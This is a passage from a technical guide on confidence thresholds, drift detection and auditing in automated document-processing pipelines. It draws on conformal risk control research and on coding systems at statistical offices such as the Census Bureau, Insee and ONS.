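Under strict settings, the accepted grades were about as accurate as human ones, but people still had to grade roughly 70% of the items. This score can catch a misreading that token probabilities miss, because it draws on the student's other answers rather than the model's confidence in its reading. However, it measures how unexpected a grade is, not whether the grade is correct. If a strong student makes a sign error and GPT-5 overlooks it, full marks still match the statistical model's prediction, so the wrong grade is accepted.

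## What a certified threshold and a drift alarm can do once inputs have changed

Learn then Test can certify that at most 1% of accepted cases are wrong, but only for cases like those in the calibration set. Researchers have proposed several ways to extend such guarantees to changed inputs. Alarms can also react to a change before anyone has labelled the new cases. Both approaches help in some situations, but each requires information about the change that a team often doesn't have.

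### Why the guarantee lapses

The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally probable. A team can ensure this within one year's invoices by choosing the calibration set from them at random, but it can't ensure it for next year's invoices, which may come from other suppliers.

If the cases are exchangeable, any new case could just as well have been in the calibration set, so the errors in that set are evidence about future errors. If the cases are not exchangeable, those errors may not be. In the running example, the threshold accepts 7,000 of 10,000 fields, and 70 of those are wrong. If next month a new form supplies 1,000 of the 10,000 fields and the model misreads all of them with high confidence, the pipeline accepts 6,300 familiar fields with 63 errors, plus the 1,000 wrong ones, for an error rate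 of 14.6%. The calibration set would have been the same if the model had read the new form correctly, so no calculation on it could have given a warning.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a paper on reasoning problems, includes a bound on the damage. For a fixed threshold,

accepted and wrong among new cases ≤ accepted and wrong among old cases + d,

where both quantities are shares of all cases and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new populations give to any event. In the example d is at most 0.10, so the share can rise from 0.7% to at most 10.7%. It actually rises to 10.6%, which shows that the bound can be nearly exact. But d depends on the correct answers as well as the pages, so unlabelled pages are not enough to calculate it.

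### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of cases has changed, old labels can still be useful. In an earlier example, handwritten fields rose from 20% to 50% of the total. To imitate the new mix, give each old case the weight

weight = share of such cases now / share in the calibration set.

Printed fields get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and handwritten ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold had accepted 6,400 printed fields with 32 errors and 600 handwritten fields with 38, so the reweighted error rate is

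(32 × 0.625 + 38 × 2.5) / (6,400 × 0.625 + 600 × 2.5) = 115 / 5,500 = 2.1%.

This is the error rate the new fields had in that example, and finding it took no new labels. The method requires that the model be as accurate on each kind of field as before and that every kind occur in the calibration set. A template from a new supplier fails the second requirement. Uneven weights also make the sample less informative. By the effective-number formula given earlier, 1,000 calibration cases with these weights give about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones.

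Real pages don't divide clearly into two kinds, so a model usually has to estimate the weights. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They then train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. If the classifier gives a calibration question probability p of being new, the question's weight is proportional to p / (1 − p).

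Reweighting was tested with 16 open models on multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the prediction sets contain the right answer. Without reweighting, every model fell well short for some pairs, and several fell short for more than half. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model but made the sets somewhat larger, which means more review in a pipeline that accepts only single-answer sets. The guaranteed coverage is also below 90%, by an amount that depends on how the scores differ between old and new questions, and measuring that difference requires new labels.

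Certifying an accepted-case error rate this way is harder still. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) also require a minimum coverage, because a system can meet an error limit by deferring almost everything. In 1,024 simulated settings, their procedure certified a threshold in 583 when it had the exact weights, but in only 8 when it estimated them. They detected no violations in either case, whereas a simpler method without the guarantee failed in 662 settings. They also prove that knowing only an upper limit on the weights is not enough in general, however large the sample. When they moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news, the procedure certified no threshold.

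### A separate threshold for each known group

Another way to handle a changing mix is to certify a threshold for each group. If every group meets the limit, any mixture of them does too, because the overall error rate is an average of the group rates. In the example above, the error rate among accepted handwritten fields was already 6.3% when the overall rate was 1%. Certifying the groups separately would have revealed this before the mix changed.

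The pipeline must identify which group each new case belongs to, and each group needs enough labels of its own to certify its threshold. A new group has no threshold, so the safe default is to send all its cases to people. A case assigned to the wrong group gets the wrong threshold, which can be worse than having none.

### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Online methods make no assumption about how the inputs change, but they need labels continuously. A common rule is

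new threshold = old threshold + γ × (e − limit),

where e is 1 if the pipeline has just accepted a wrong case and 0 otherwise. With a 10% limit and a step size γ of 0.01, each accepted error raises the threshold by 0.009 and every other case lowers it by 0.001. Over a long period this tends to hold accepted errors near 10% of all cases, which is a looser condition than a 10% error rate among accepted cases. At 50% coverage, 20% of accepted cases could be wrong.

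*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared an online rule with fixed thresholds for extraction and question answering. With the data in their original order, by publication date or source document, fixed thresholds exceeded the error limit in 15 of 25 configurations and the online rule exceeded it in one. When the threshold was applied to a different dataset, both methods exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 tests. The models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time on those datasets. Given the ceiling on coverage described earlier, any method would have had to defer at least 33% to 82% of cases to meet the 10% limit.

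The rule in Kotte's paper has the opposite sign from the one above, in both the formula and the explanation, so it would loosen the threshold after an error. If the experiments used that version, we can learn little from their results about online adjustment in general.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests online adjustment under much harsher conditions. Its developers arranged medical and mathematical questions in deliberately unfavourable orders, making 16 settings:

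| Method | Settings where it exceeded the limit | Settings where it accepted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Online adjustment | 15 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold | 14 | 0 |
| Learn then Test | 4 | 10 |
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 |

Learn then Test exceeded the limit in four of the six settings where it accepted anything. The paper's own method, which keeps testing the evidence as labels arrive, never exceeded the limit but accepted nothing in more than half the settings. Real document streams are probably less difficult than these settings, but feedback on them is much slower.

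Kotte also proves that labels on accepted cases alone cannot support a guarantee against arbitrary change. A similar continuous test with labels for every case stayed within the limit in all 16 dataset transfers. In document processing, reviewers label only the deferred cases, so an online method would also need random checks of accepted cases.

### SHIFT-JEV: a certified threshold in changed environments

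Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested several of these ideas together on text classification. They used two small language models, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, which choose from a numbered list of options. They fine-tuned both on news topics, film reviews, yes-or-no questions and school science questions, then tested them in ten changed environments:

- new subject matter: messages to a bank with 77 possible purposes (Banking77), financial tweets with 20 topics (Twitter-Fin), general exam questions (MMLU) and another set of science questions;
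- a different class mix: news articles in which the most common topic is 10 or 100 times as frequent as the rarest;
- requests of which half fit none of the specific options, with "none of the above" as a choice;
- altered options: reordered, reworded, or with a wrong option added that closely resembles another.

The threshold tests leave out the additional science questions because data from that source helped set the thresholds. Nine environments and three training runs give 27 tests per model.

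The learned uncertainty score comes from a logistic regression on the highest option probability, the gap between the top two, how spread out the probabilities are, and the number of options. The researchers trained it to predict errors on the familiar tasks and on two other datasets that stood in for future change. They certified thresholds with Learn then Test for a 10% error limit at 90% confidence. The full system adds other signals and gives inputs that look unfamiliar a stricter threshold if one is available. Coverage is the average over the nine environments:

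| Score and threshold | Smaller model: tests over the limit | Smaller model: coverage | Larger model: tests over the limit | Larger model: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Learned uncertainty score | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 6 of 27 | 60.1% |
| Learned score, stricter of two thresholds for every input | 3 of 27 | 35.0% | 2 of 27 | 52.0% |
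| Conformal sets with one answer | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% |

The learned score's advantage was probably that its values were more comparable across environments, since it did not rank errors noticeably better than the highest probability did. A probability of 0.6 is weak evidence with two options but may be strong evidence with 77, and the learned score takes the number of options into account. Conformal sets did badly because they don't limit the error rate among accepted cases.

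Saeed and colleagues certified one threshold on familiar tasks and another on the stand-in datasets. Applying the stricter of the two to every input gave the fewest failures, but they noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs another test. Choosing a threshold by how unfamiliar an input looked made almost no difference, because the threshold for unfamiliar inputs was rarely the stricter one.

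Even without drift, a certificate at 90% confidence could fail about three times in 27 tests. The count of three to six failures is less reassuring than this comparison may suggest, because it includes tests where the system accepted nothing and so could not fail. On Banking77 and Twitter-Fin, the system could safely accept little, since even the 5% of answers in which the smaller model was most confident were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

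With a 5% limit, the full system had no failures, but it accepted 0% of changed inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. In five of the six training runs, it also deferred every familiar input. It had only 400 labelled cases from the familiar tasks to certify its threshold, and a threshold could pass only if the cases it accepted were almost free of errors. The learned score, certified on 700 cases, accepted 20% and 51% of changed inputs but exceeded the limit in 4 and 7 of 27 tests.

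### Alarms that need no labels

Saeed and colleagues also built streams of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 from a changed environment, and tested whether alarms noticed. The alarms watch different signals:

- Scores: the software adds up how far each confidence score departs from its usual level, subtracts a small allowance each time, and never lets the total fall below zero. Ordinary variation cancels out, but a lasting change makes the total grow until it sets off the alarm.
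- Embeddings: the same running total, applied to each input's distance from its nearest neighbours among familiar inputs.
- Predicted labels: the software counts the predicted classes in the last 50 decisions and calculates Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

Suppose a model normally labels 40 of 50 pages as invoices and 10 as receipts, but now labels 25 as each. The chi-squared statistic is 225/40 + 225/10 = 28.1. If nothing had really changed, it would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of windows.

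The table gives the share of streams in which each alarm went off when all 200 later inputs came from the changed environment, for the smaller and then the larger model:

| Signal | New subject matter | Requests outside the options | Class mix | Altered options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 98% / 97% | 98% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 34% / 8% | 2% / 5% |
| Embedding distance | 97% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 6% / 5% |
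| Predicted labels | 97% / 94% | 94% / 98% | 95% / 99% | 70% / 64% | 6% / 10% |

New subject matter set off these alarms within 6 to 22 inputs on average. Only the predicted-label alarm detected a change in class mix, after about 36 inputs. The others missed it because each article still looked normal and the model was as confident as before. When only half the later inputs came from the changed mix, the predicted-label alarm still detected 80% and 86% of the changes.

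If the false-alarm rates are for streams of 400 inputs, a pipeline making 10,000 decisions a day would get about two false alarms a day from monitoring predicted labels, so it would need a higher alarm level or a longer window. Extracted amounts and names have no fixed list of labels, but a team could track the mix of document types, currencies, handwritten pages or blank fields in the same way. None of these alarms can detect a change in the rule for what is correct, such as the redefined "total" described earlier.

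### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A drift alarm detects a change in inputs, whether or not the model is making more mistakes. It went off for both models on the news articles with the most uneven class mix. The smaller model's accuracy on those articles was 89%, compared with 79% on familiar tasks, because news was easier than the average familiar task. The larger model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%.

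Unfamiliarity also predicts individual errors poorly. A score based only on embedding distance had an AUROC for errors of 0.54 with the smaller model and 0.50 with the larger one, where 0.50 is chance. Some unfamiliar requests were easy, and some exam questions that resembled familiar ones got confident wrong answers. Liang and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs lets through errors on familiar ones, and an imperfect detector also rejects familiar inputs that the model classified correctly.

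Adding distance to the learned score made SHIFT-JEV worse. Over the three error limits tested, failures rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Schmaltz (2025) nevertheless reports in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* that a score with distance built in is more robust to changed inputs than ordinary option probabilities. The different results could come from how the two designs use distance. Schmaltz's formula always makes the probabilities more even as distance grows, until every option is equally likely. SHIFT-JEV's regression had to learn how distance related to errors from two stand-in datasets, and the relationship it learned did not hold elsewhere.

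### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proposes a simple way to estimate how many new outputs are wrong before anyone labels them, which would help after an alarm. If the model is right on 90% of old cases, the method uses the score that 90% of old cases exceed as a cutoff. If 82% of new cases exceed that cutoff, the estimated accuracy on new cases is 82%. In the paper's image and text experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

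An estimate based on a model's scores fails when the scores rise while accuracy falls. Before fine-tuning, SHIFT-JEV's smaller model was right on only 27.6% of the financial tweets and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.58. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 86%, and an estimate based on its scores could have been badly wrong.

Better statistics cannot remove this problem entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that finding a model's accuracy on new data without labels is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible model for that data. Every method therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not, about how the data has changed. In the example of the redefined "total", the same pages and outputs are compatible with high accuracy under one definition and low accuracy under another.

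Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared nine existing methods of estimating a model's accuracy with their own on 18 sets of changed images. Their method compares the model's predictions with a blend of those predictions and the predictions of a second, more general model. Its estimates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with about 8.5 for the method from Garg and colleagues and 12.3 for using average confidence as the estimate. The best method varied by dataset. On handwritten digits, a correction based on average confidence was off by 2.0 points and the new method by 12.4, but on one set of small photographs the correction was off by 11.5 and the new method by 2.1. These are errors in estimating overall accuracy, and an estimate that is off by six points cannot show whether a pipeline meets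 a 1% error limit on accepted cases.

Adjusting an accuracy estimate for visible changes in the inputs may also give false reassurance. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that such an adjustment overestimated accuracy on altered mathematics problems, and did so by more when the logic of the problems had changed than when mostly the numbers had changed. An invoice that looks ordinary but calculates tax differently could cause the same kind of error.

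### Responding to an alarm

Since labels are the only general way to settle the question, an alarm should lead to some labelling. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Raise the threshold at once, or defer every case from the affected group if the team can identify it.
2. Label a random sample of the new cases, including ones the pipeline would accept, and calculate the overall error rate, which limits how many cases the pipeline can accept.
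3. Recalibrate the score if it still ranks errors well, or retrain it if it doesn't.
4. Certify a new threshold on labels that played no part in step 3.
5. Add the new documents to the alarm's reference data, so that it doesn't keep reacting to them.

The full sequence seems to be untested on documents, but there is evidence for some of the steps. For step 1, Saeed and colleagues compared the learned score under an unchanged threshold with the full system, which switches to its stricter threshold after an alarm:

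| Changed inputs | Model | Streams over the 10% limit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Smaller | 98% → 44% | 18% → 9% |
| Exam questions | Larger | 100% → 84% | 67% → 59% |
| News, most uneven mix | Larger | 20% → 0% | 94% → 86% |
| Requests outside the options | Smaller | 20% → 38% | 14% → 5% |

The full system usually did better, but in the last row it accepted fewer cases and exceeded the limit more often. The two systems also use different scores and thresholds, so the switch may not account for all of the improvement. A stricter threshold is a sensible temporary measure, but if the score no longer ranks cases by how likely the model is to be right, the only safe option is to send every case to a human.

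The support for step 2 is mainly mathematical. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, under unrestricted change, a labelled sample is enough to build reliable prediction sets for each class, but old labels and unlabelled new inputs are not. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels. The same holds for a simple error rate. If 20% of cases are wrong, 100 labels give a margin of about eight percentage points and 400 give about four.

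Step 3 has the most direct support. In one of the extraction tests described earlier, about 120 labelled fields restored much of the lost ranking, though not for every kind of confidence. With so few labels, it may be best to leave the extraction model unchanged. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends training a small separate model to predict where the original model is right, because a flexible model retrained on a small sample can learn the noise in the labels and become overconfident.

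Saeed and colleagues also tested step 4 after retraining the classifier on each new task. They used 160 labelled cases per task for certification. For requests outside the options, the system accepted 44.5% with the smaller model and 67.0% with the larger one, with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%. It still accepted nothing from Banking77. On the familiar tasks, the smaller model's error rate was 11.6%, slightly above the limit.

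The failure was worse on the financial tweets. The smaller model accepted 5 of 400 and got 2 wrong, and the larger accepted 22 of 300 and got 6 wrong. Certifying a 10% error limit at 90% confidence takes at least 22 accepted cases without an error. At the same acceptance rates, a threshold would have accepted only about 2 to 12 of the 160 labelled tweets, too few to certify it. So the system had probably assigned these tweets to another group and used that group's threshold.

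A 1% limit requires far more labels, as calculated earlier, so if a supplier sends only a few invoices a month, checking them all by hand takes less work.

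## Auditing the cases that passed without review

A team needs labels for accepted cases to certify or repair a threshold, but reviewers normally see only the cases the pipeline defers. To find out how often accepted fields are wrong, the team has to pick some at random and have people check them against the page.

### What reviewers' corrections leave out

In the running example, reviewers check 3,000 deferred fields and correct 930. If errors among the 7,000 accepted fields double from 70 to 140, the reviewers may still see the same 3,000 fields and make the same 930 corrections, so their work would not reveal the increase.

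*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) treats selective labelling as a form of sample selection bias, because the labelled cases are not a random sample of all cases. A model trained only on the labelled cases has to extrapolate to the rest, and nobody can measure its accuracy on them.

Recalibrating on corrections alone has the same problem. If the threshold is 0.90 and every corrected field scored below it, the corrections contain no information about the accepted fields, which all scored higher. The result can be worse if other checks also defer fields. Suppose 1,000 fields score 0.95 and 50 are wrong, and a sum check defers 100 of them, including 30 of the wrong ones. The error rate is 30% among the deferred fields, but 5% for all 1,000 and 2.2% for the 900 accepted. Recalibrating on the deferred fields would lower the score to 0.70, and the pipeline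 would start deferring all 1,000.

Anyone retraining a model must decide whether to train on the outputs it accepted without review. In *Retraining strategies for an economic activity classification model*, Faria, Randriamanana and Seimandi describe how the French statistical office Insee assigns industry codes to newly registered companies. The system accepts a code if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a large enough margin, and people choose the rest. New training data comes from the company register, which contains both kinds of codes. Leaving out the automatic codes would remove most of the easy cases, but including them could teach the next model the current one's mistakes. Faria and colleagues expect a new type of business to get a low score and therefore a manual code. If it gets a wrong code with a high score, that code enters the register as if it were correct.

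Companies can contest their codes, and several successful complaints about similar businesses alert Insee to a systematic error. Complaints cover accepted cases only when someone notices the mistake and has a reason to report it, which an overpaid supplier may not have.

Lonkar recommends starting in shadow mode, where the system produces outputs but people still do all the work. Every case the system would have accepted then gets a human answer for comparison. Once automatic acceptance begins, random audits have to replace these comparisons.

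### Choosing which accepted cases to check

Suppose a pipeline reads 9,000 fields from familiar suppliers and 1,000 from a new one:

| | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Accepted-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar suppliers | 7,200 (80%) | 36 | 0.5% |
| New supplier | 600 (60%) | 48 | 8.0% |
| All | 7,800 | 84 | 1.1% |

The overall error rate of 1.1% looks reasonable, but the new supplier accounts for 48 of the 84 errors. A uniform random sample of 300 accepted fields would contain about 23 from the new supplier. The expected number of its errors in the sample is

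300 × 48 / 7,800 = 1.8.

The sample has a 15% chance of containing none of them and a 44% chance of containing at most one. Even if the audit estimated the overall rate well, it would probably not show where the errors came from.

The team can instead sample the new supplier more heavily. For the same 300 checks, the table compares three ways to divide them, using the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate:

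| Familiar / new fields checked | Expected errors from new supplier | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, new supplier's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 / 23 (uniform) | 1.8 | 0.60 points | 5.7 points |
| 227 / 73 | 5.8 | 0.50 points | 3.2 points |
| 150 / 150 | 12 | 0.56 points | 2.2 points |

The second option gives the most precise overall rate. It divides the checks in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate, so it needs a rough estimate of those rates from a pilot audit. An equal split is simpler and better for judging the new supplier, but 150 familiar fields are too few to confirm a low error rate. Even if all 150 were right, the team could rule out only error rates above about 2% with 95% confidence. The sample sizes given earlier for certifying a limit apply to each group separately.

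Heavier sampling of one group distorts the raw total, so the team has to reweight the results:

overall error rate = Σ (group's share of accepted cases) × (error rate in group's sample).

With the equal split, the expected result is about 13 errors in 300 checks, or 4.3%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of accepted fields, 92.3% and 7.7%, brings the estimate back to 1.1%. The weighting works only if every accepted field had some chance of selection and the team recorded that chance.

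Cases that scored just above the threshold also deserve heavier sampling. *Creating an Automated Industry and Occupation Coding Process* (Thompson, Kornbau and Vesely, 2014) describes a US Census Bureau system that codes written answers about people's work. When the system accepted the highest-scoring 40% of occupation codes, 5.3% disagreed with clerks' codes. When it accepted 43%, the overall disagreement rate rose to 5.9%, which implies that about 13% of the additional codes disagreed. If an audit finds most errors in such a narrow band, raising the threshold slightly would remove them from the accepted cases.

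*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also groups outputs by confidence before sampling them for human checks. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because they determine only how heavily the team samples each group, and the weights correct for uneven sampling.

A team can't always predict which cases are risky, so part of the sample should remain random. Community Pharmacy England's *Prescription Pricing Audits* describes how analysts checking payments to pharmacies recalculate the price of higher-risk items and of a random sample of the rest, to catch systematic problems early. In Scotland, random checks cover every contractor each year, according to NHS National Services Scotland's *What we delivered in 2025*. A document pipeline could check the first 30 accepted fields from each new supplier. If 8% of fields are wrong and errors are independent, this check has a 92%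 chance of finding at least one error.

Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid if a team checks them repeatedly and stops the audit as soon as the results look clear. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) use intervals that remain valid however often people look, and direct more checks to the labels whose errors matter most. This reduced the number of expert reviews in a study of Kenyan wildlife records, though they warn that more general methods with the same guarantee can require too many reviews to be practical.

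### Auditors who don't see the score

Auditors should record their own reading before they see the model's value, and they should not see its confidence score. Mixing accepted fields into the ordinary review queue also helps, because auditors then don't know which ones the pipeline accepted.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which codes written descriptions of workplace injuries, ran a careful audit of this kind (Measure, 2017, *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*). It took 1,000 random cases, hid their existing codes and gave each case to three experts in different regions, who worked independently. National staff settled their disagreements. On average, two experts agreed only 70.4% of the time. The bureau's usual manual process had matched the final occupation code in 68.3% of cases, so using one ordinary coder's answers as the truth would have made the audit very unreliable.

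Reading an invoice total is much less ambiguous than classifying an injury, so most document fields probably don't need three readers. But a second reading makes sense for critical fields and for disagreements between the auditor and the model. Faria and colleagues found that when two models agreed with each other but not with the human coder, it was often unclear whether the human was right. They plan to give difficult descriptions to a second person who can't see the first code.

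They also warn that using the models' answers to decide which cases get a second reading could bias the results. As with faulty reference labels, a sample of the agreements needs rechecking.

An audit doesn't have to take long. Insee's coders took about a minute per description, or about 140 hours for the roughly 8,400 they had labelled. At that speed, an audit of 300 fields would take five hours.

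### Error rates from systems in use

Published figures from working systems rarely separate cases accepted without review from the rest. The 0.7% error rate for the Bengali index pages came from a test on held-out villages, and Jin and colleagues tested the bank's system on public datasets, not on its live documents.

Statistical offices and prescription services provide more evidence about systems in use. *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*, from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), covers an existing coding tool and a possible replacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* gives coverage for the injury survey. In England, NHSBSA (2021) reports accuracy for the prescriptions it processes to pay pharmacies. The main figures are:

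| System | Threshold | Coverage | Error rate | Who measured it and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, industry | Set using expert codes | 56% | 4.5% of accepted | The bureau, against clerks' codes on held-out data |
| US Census Bureau, occupation | Set using expert codes | 43% | 5.9% of accepted | The bureau, against clerks' codes on held-out data |
| Existing UK tool, occupation | Not given | About 65% | Under 10% of accepted | The tool's owners; method not given |
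| Same UK tool, census test | Not given | 62% | 14% of accepted | ONS researchers, against reference codes |
| US injury survey, 2023 | Not given | 81% | Not given | – |
| French company register | Not given | Not given | 20% of all cases | Insee, on a small hand-coded set |
| English prescriptions, 2019/20 | Not given | Not given | 0.11% of all items | NHSBSA, from checks on 600,000 items |

The Census Bureau's figures measure how often the model and the clerks disagreed, and some of those disagreements were the clerks' mistakes. To set the threshold, the bureau had its most experienced clerks recode 2,000 cases on which the model and the original clerk disagreed. It then placed the cutoff near the point where the model started to do worse than the clerks. By 2024, the cutoff was a probability of 88% for both industry and occupation (Zakrzeski, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Improving the American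 Community Survey's Industry and Occupation Autocoding Process*).

The system used for the 2000 Census shows why later checks matter. It coded about 55% of answers automatically, but a review found disagreement rates of roughly 10% for industry and 13% for occupation. For the newer system, Thompson and colleagues describe monthly samples that concentrate on the least reliable codes, but report no results. Zakrzeski and colleagues list a quality control process as future work, perhaps for the language model they were developing as a replacement.

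The two error rates for the UK tool differ noticeably, and the higher one comes from the test with a documented method. The proposed replacement, a statistical model, did better on census occupations. With a threshold of 0.6, it accepted 73% with a 5% error rate. The researchers then trained a version on census and labour survey data, set thresholds for at least 95% accuracy, and applied it to three other surveys:

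| New survey | Coverage | Accepted-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus infections | 66% | 10% |
| Earnings | 67% | 13% |
| Graduates' jobs | 48% | 19% |

In a test rather than live use, all three missed the target, and the worst error rate was almost four times the intended maximum.

For the injury survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of codes assigned automatically, but no error rate alongside it for the codes accepted without review. That share reached about 92% in 2021–22, then fell to 81% in 2023 after a change in the classification system. *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows a drop from 95% to 72% for the nature of the injury. More cases therefore went to people, but the drop does not show whether the codes that still passed were as accurate as before. In 2020, the bureau took a more direct precaution and had people code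 every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona". In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure recommends holding back a sample of cases and continuing to reassess the system.

Insee also still divides cases between automatic coding and human review, but its *Classification of business activities by machine learning* (2026) gives no error rate for the automatically coded cases either. When companies began to describe their activities in their own words through a new online portal, the share of cases coded automatically fell to 30%. A rise in errors among those cases would have been harder to notice than that drop.

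NHSBSA's accuracy rate for prescriptions combines very different cases. Paper information that the software can't read confidently goes to an operator, but the rate covers the whole process, including items that operators handled. NHSBSA's *Background Information and Methodology* reports that 97% of prescriptions in 2024/25 were electronic. If all of those were right, an overall error rate of 0.1% would allow 3.3% of the paper ones to be wrong. An organisation that wants to know whether its threshold works for paper would need to report separately on the paper items its software accepted without review.

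High accuracy on old test data can't safely replace an audit. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) cites a French model that was 97.4% accurate on products with existing labels. On new data from discount shops, the products it coded correctly made up only 41.4% of spending. Both figures cover all cases, not just those accepted without review, and they use different units, but the difference in units is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

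### Common types of accepted error

Outputs usually need a high confidence score to skip review, so the errors that get through tend to be ones the model is confident about. Many are systematic misreadings, which the model repeats whenever it sees the same form or wording. A second model may make the same errors. In Insee's comparison, the simpler model disagreed with the human coder on 25% of descriptions, and a more complex model gave the same code as the simpler one on about two thirds of those. Some of the human codes were doubtful, but checking only the cases where the two models disagreed would have missed any real model errors in that group.

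Because systematic errors repeat, auditors should group them by supplier, field and type of mistake. The Census Bureau did this by looking for codes that its model used much more or less often than clerks did. For example, the model often chose "elementary and secondary education" when clerks had chosen a college or another type of school. The bureau then added rules for common, straightforward confusions. At 40% coverage, disagreement on occupation fell from 6.3% to 5.3%.

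Another common error is putting a correctly read value in the wrong field. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a model named the employee who had requested a purchase as the supplier. In another, it added a radio station's call sign to a company name. Both answers had high stated confidence. These values can look right to auditors who see only a close-up of the extracted text, so auditors need the whole page and a clear definition of the field.

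The model may also supply a plausible value for a field that is absent from the page. As with test sets, auditors can count these errors only if the audit includes such fields and allows "absent" as an answer.

The opposite mistake, accepting a blank when the page contains a value, is easier to overlook because an audit of filled fields will never find it. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows how much such misses can matter in a different task, in which the language model Qwen flagged LinkedIn records with a particular characteristic. In a pilot audit, people read 350 records without seeing the labels and found 62 that the model had missed and 8 that it had wrongly flagged. The paper estimates that the full data contain 22 misses for every false flag. This ratio is higher than the pilot's, presumably because the estimate corrects for heavier sampling of flagged records. Accepted blanks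 should therefore be a separate group in the audit sample.

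## What reviewers catch, miss and have time for

Audits of accepted cases cover only part of a pipeline's errors, because reviewers also miss some wrong values in the deferred cases and sometimes change a right value to a wrong one.

### The error rate of the whole pipeline

Both sources of error belong in one figure:

pipeline error rate = coverage × accepted-case error rate + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' remaining error rate,

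where the last term uses the share of deferred cases that are still wrong after review. With 70% coverage, a 1% error rate among accepted fields and 3% of deferred fields still wrong after review,

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 3% = 0.7% + 0.9% = 1.6%.

Reviewers handle less than a third of the fields here but leave more than half of the errors. Halving the error rate after review would lower the total error rate to 1.15%, while halving the error rate among accepted cases at the same coverage would lower it only to 1.25%.

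Raising the threshold sends the lowest-scoring accepted fields to reviewers. This helps only if the model is wrong on those fields more often than the reviewers would be. If reviewers left 3% of any batch wrong, raising the threshold would stop helping once the model's error rate on the next fields to defer fell below 3%. Deferring all the remaining fields would then raise the overall error rate to 3%.

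A constant 3% is too simple, though, because reviewers who receive fewer errors have fewer to overlook. Suppose they miss 7.5% of wrong values and spoil 1% of right ones. Of the 3,000 deferred fields in the running example, 930 were wrong, so reviewers leave 70 of those errors and add 21 new ones, which gives the 3%. If e is the error rate before review, m the share of errors missed and b the share of right values spoiled, review reduces errors only when

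e > b / (1 − m + b) = 0.01 / 0.935 = 1.1%.

The 7,000 accepted fields have an error rate of 1%, just below this limit. Reviewing all of them would leave about 75 errors instead of 70, so checking everything would not make this pipeline more accurate, even if reviewers had unlimited time.

### When the queue grows

The first sign of drift is often extra work for reviewers. If coverage falls from 70% to 50%, the share of fields deferred to reviewers rises from 30% to 50%, and their work grows by two thirds. A team that can check 3,000 fields a day now receives 5,000. After a five-day week, 10,000 fields are waiting, which is more than three days' work even if no new ones arrive.

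The team can let fields wait, add reviewers, check each field faster or lower the threshold. The table shows how many errors each choice might leave in a day's 10,000 fields if accepted fields still have a 1% error rate and experienced reviewers still leave 3% wrong. The other rates are made up for illustration.

| Response | Assumption | Wrong values | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let 2,000 fields wait | – | 140 of 8,000 finished | 1.8% |
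| Add reviewers | New reviewers leave 5% wrong | 240 | 2.4% |
| Check more quickly | All reviewers leave 5% wrong | 300 | 3.0% |
| Lower the threshold | 10% of the extra accepted fields are wrong | 340 | 3.4% |

Letting fields wait for review adds no wrong values, but it delays payments and records, and it works only if the team can repair the pipeline soon. If reviewers check faster instead, they spend 40% less time on each field.

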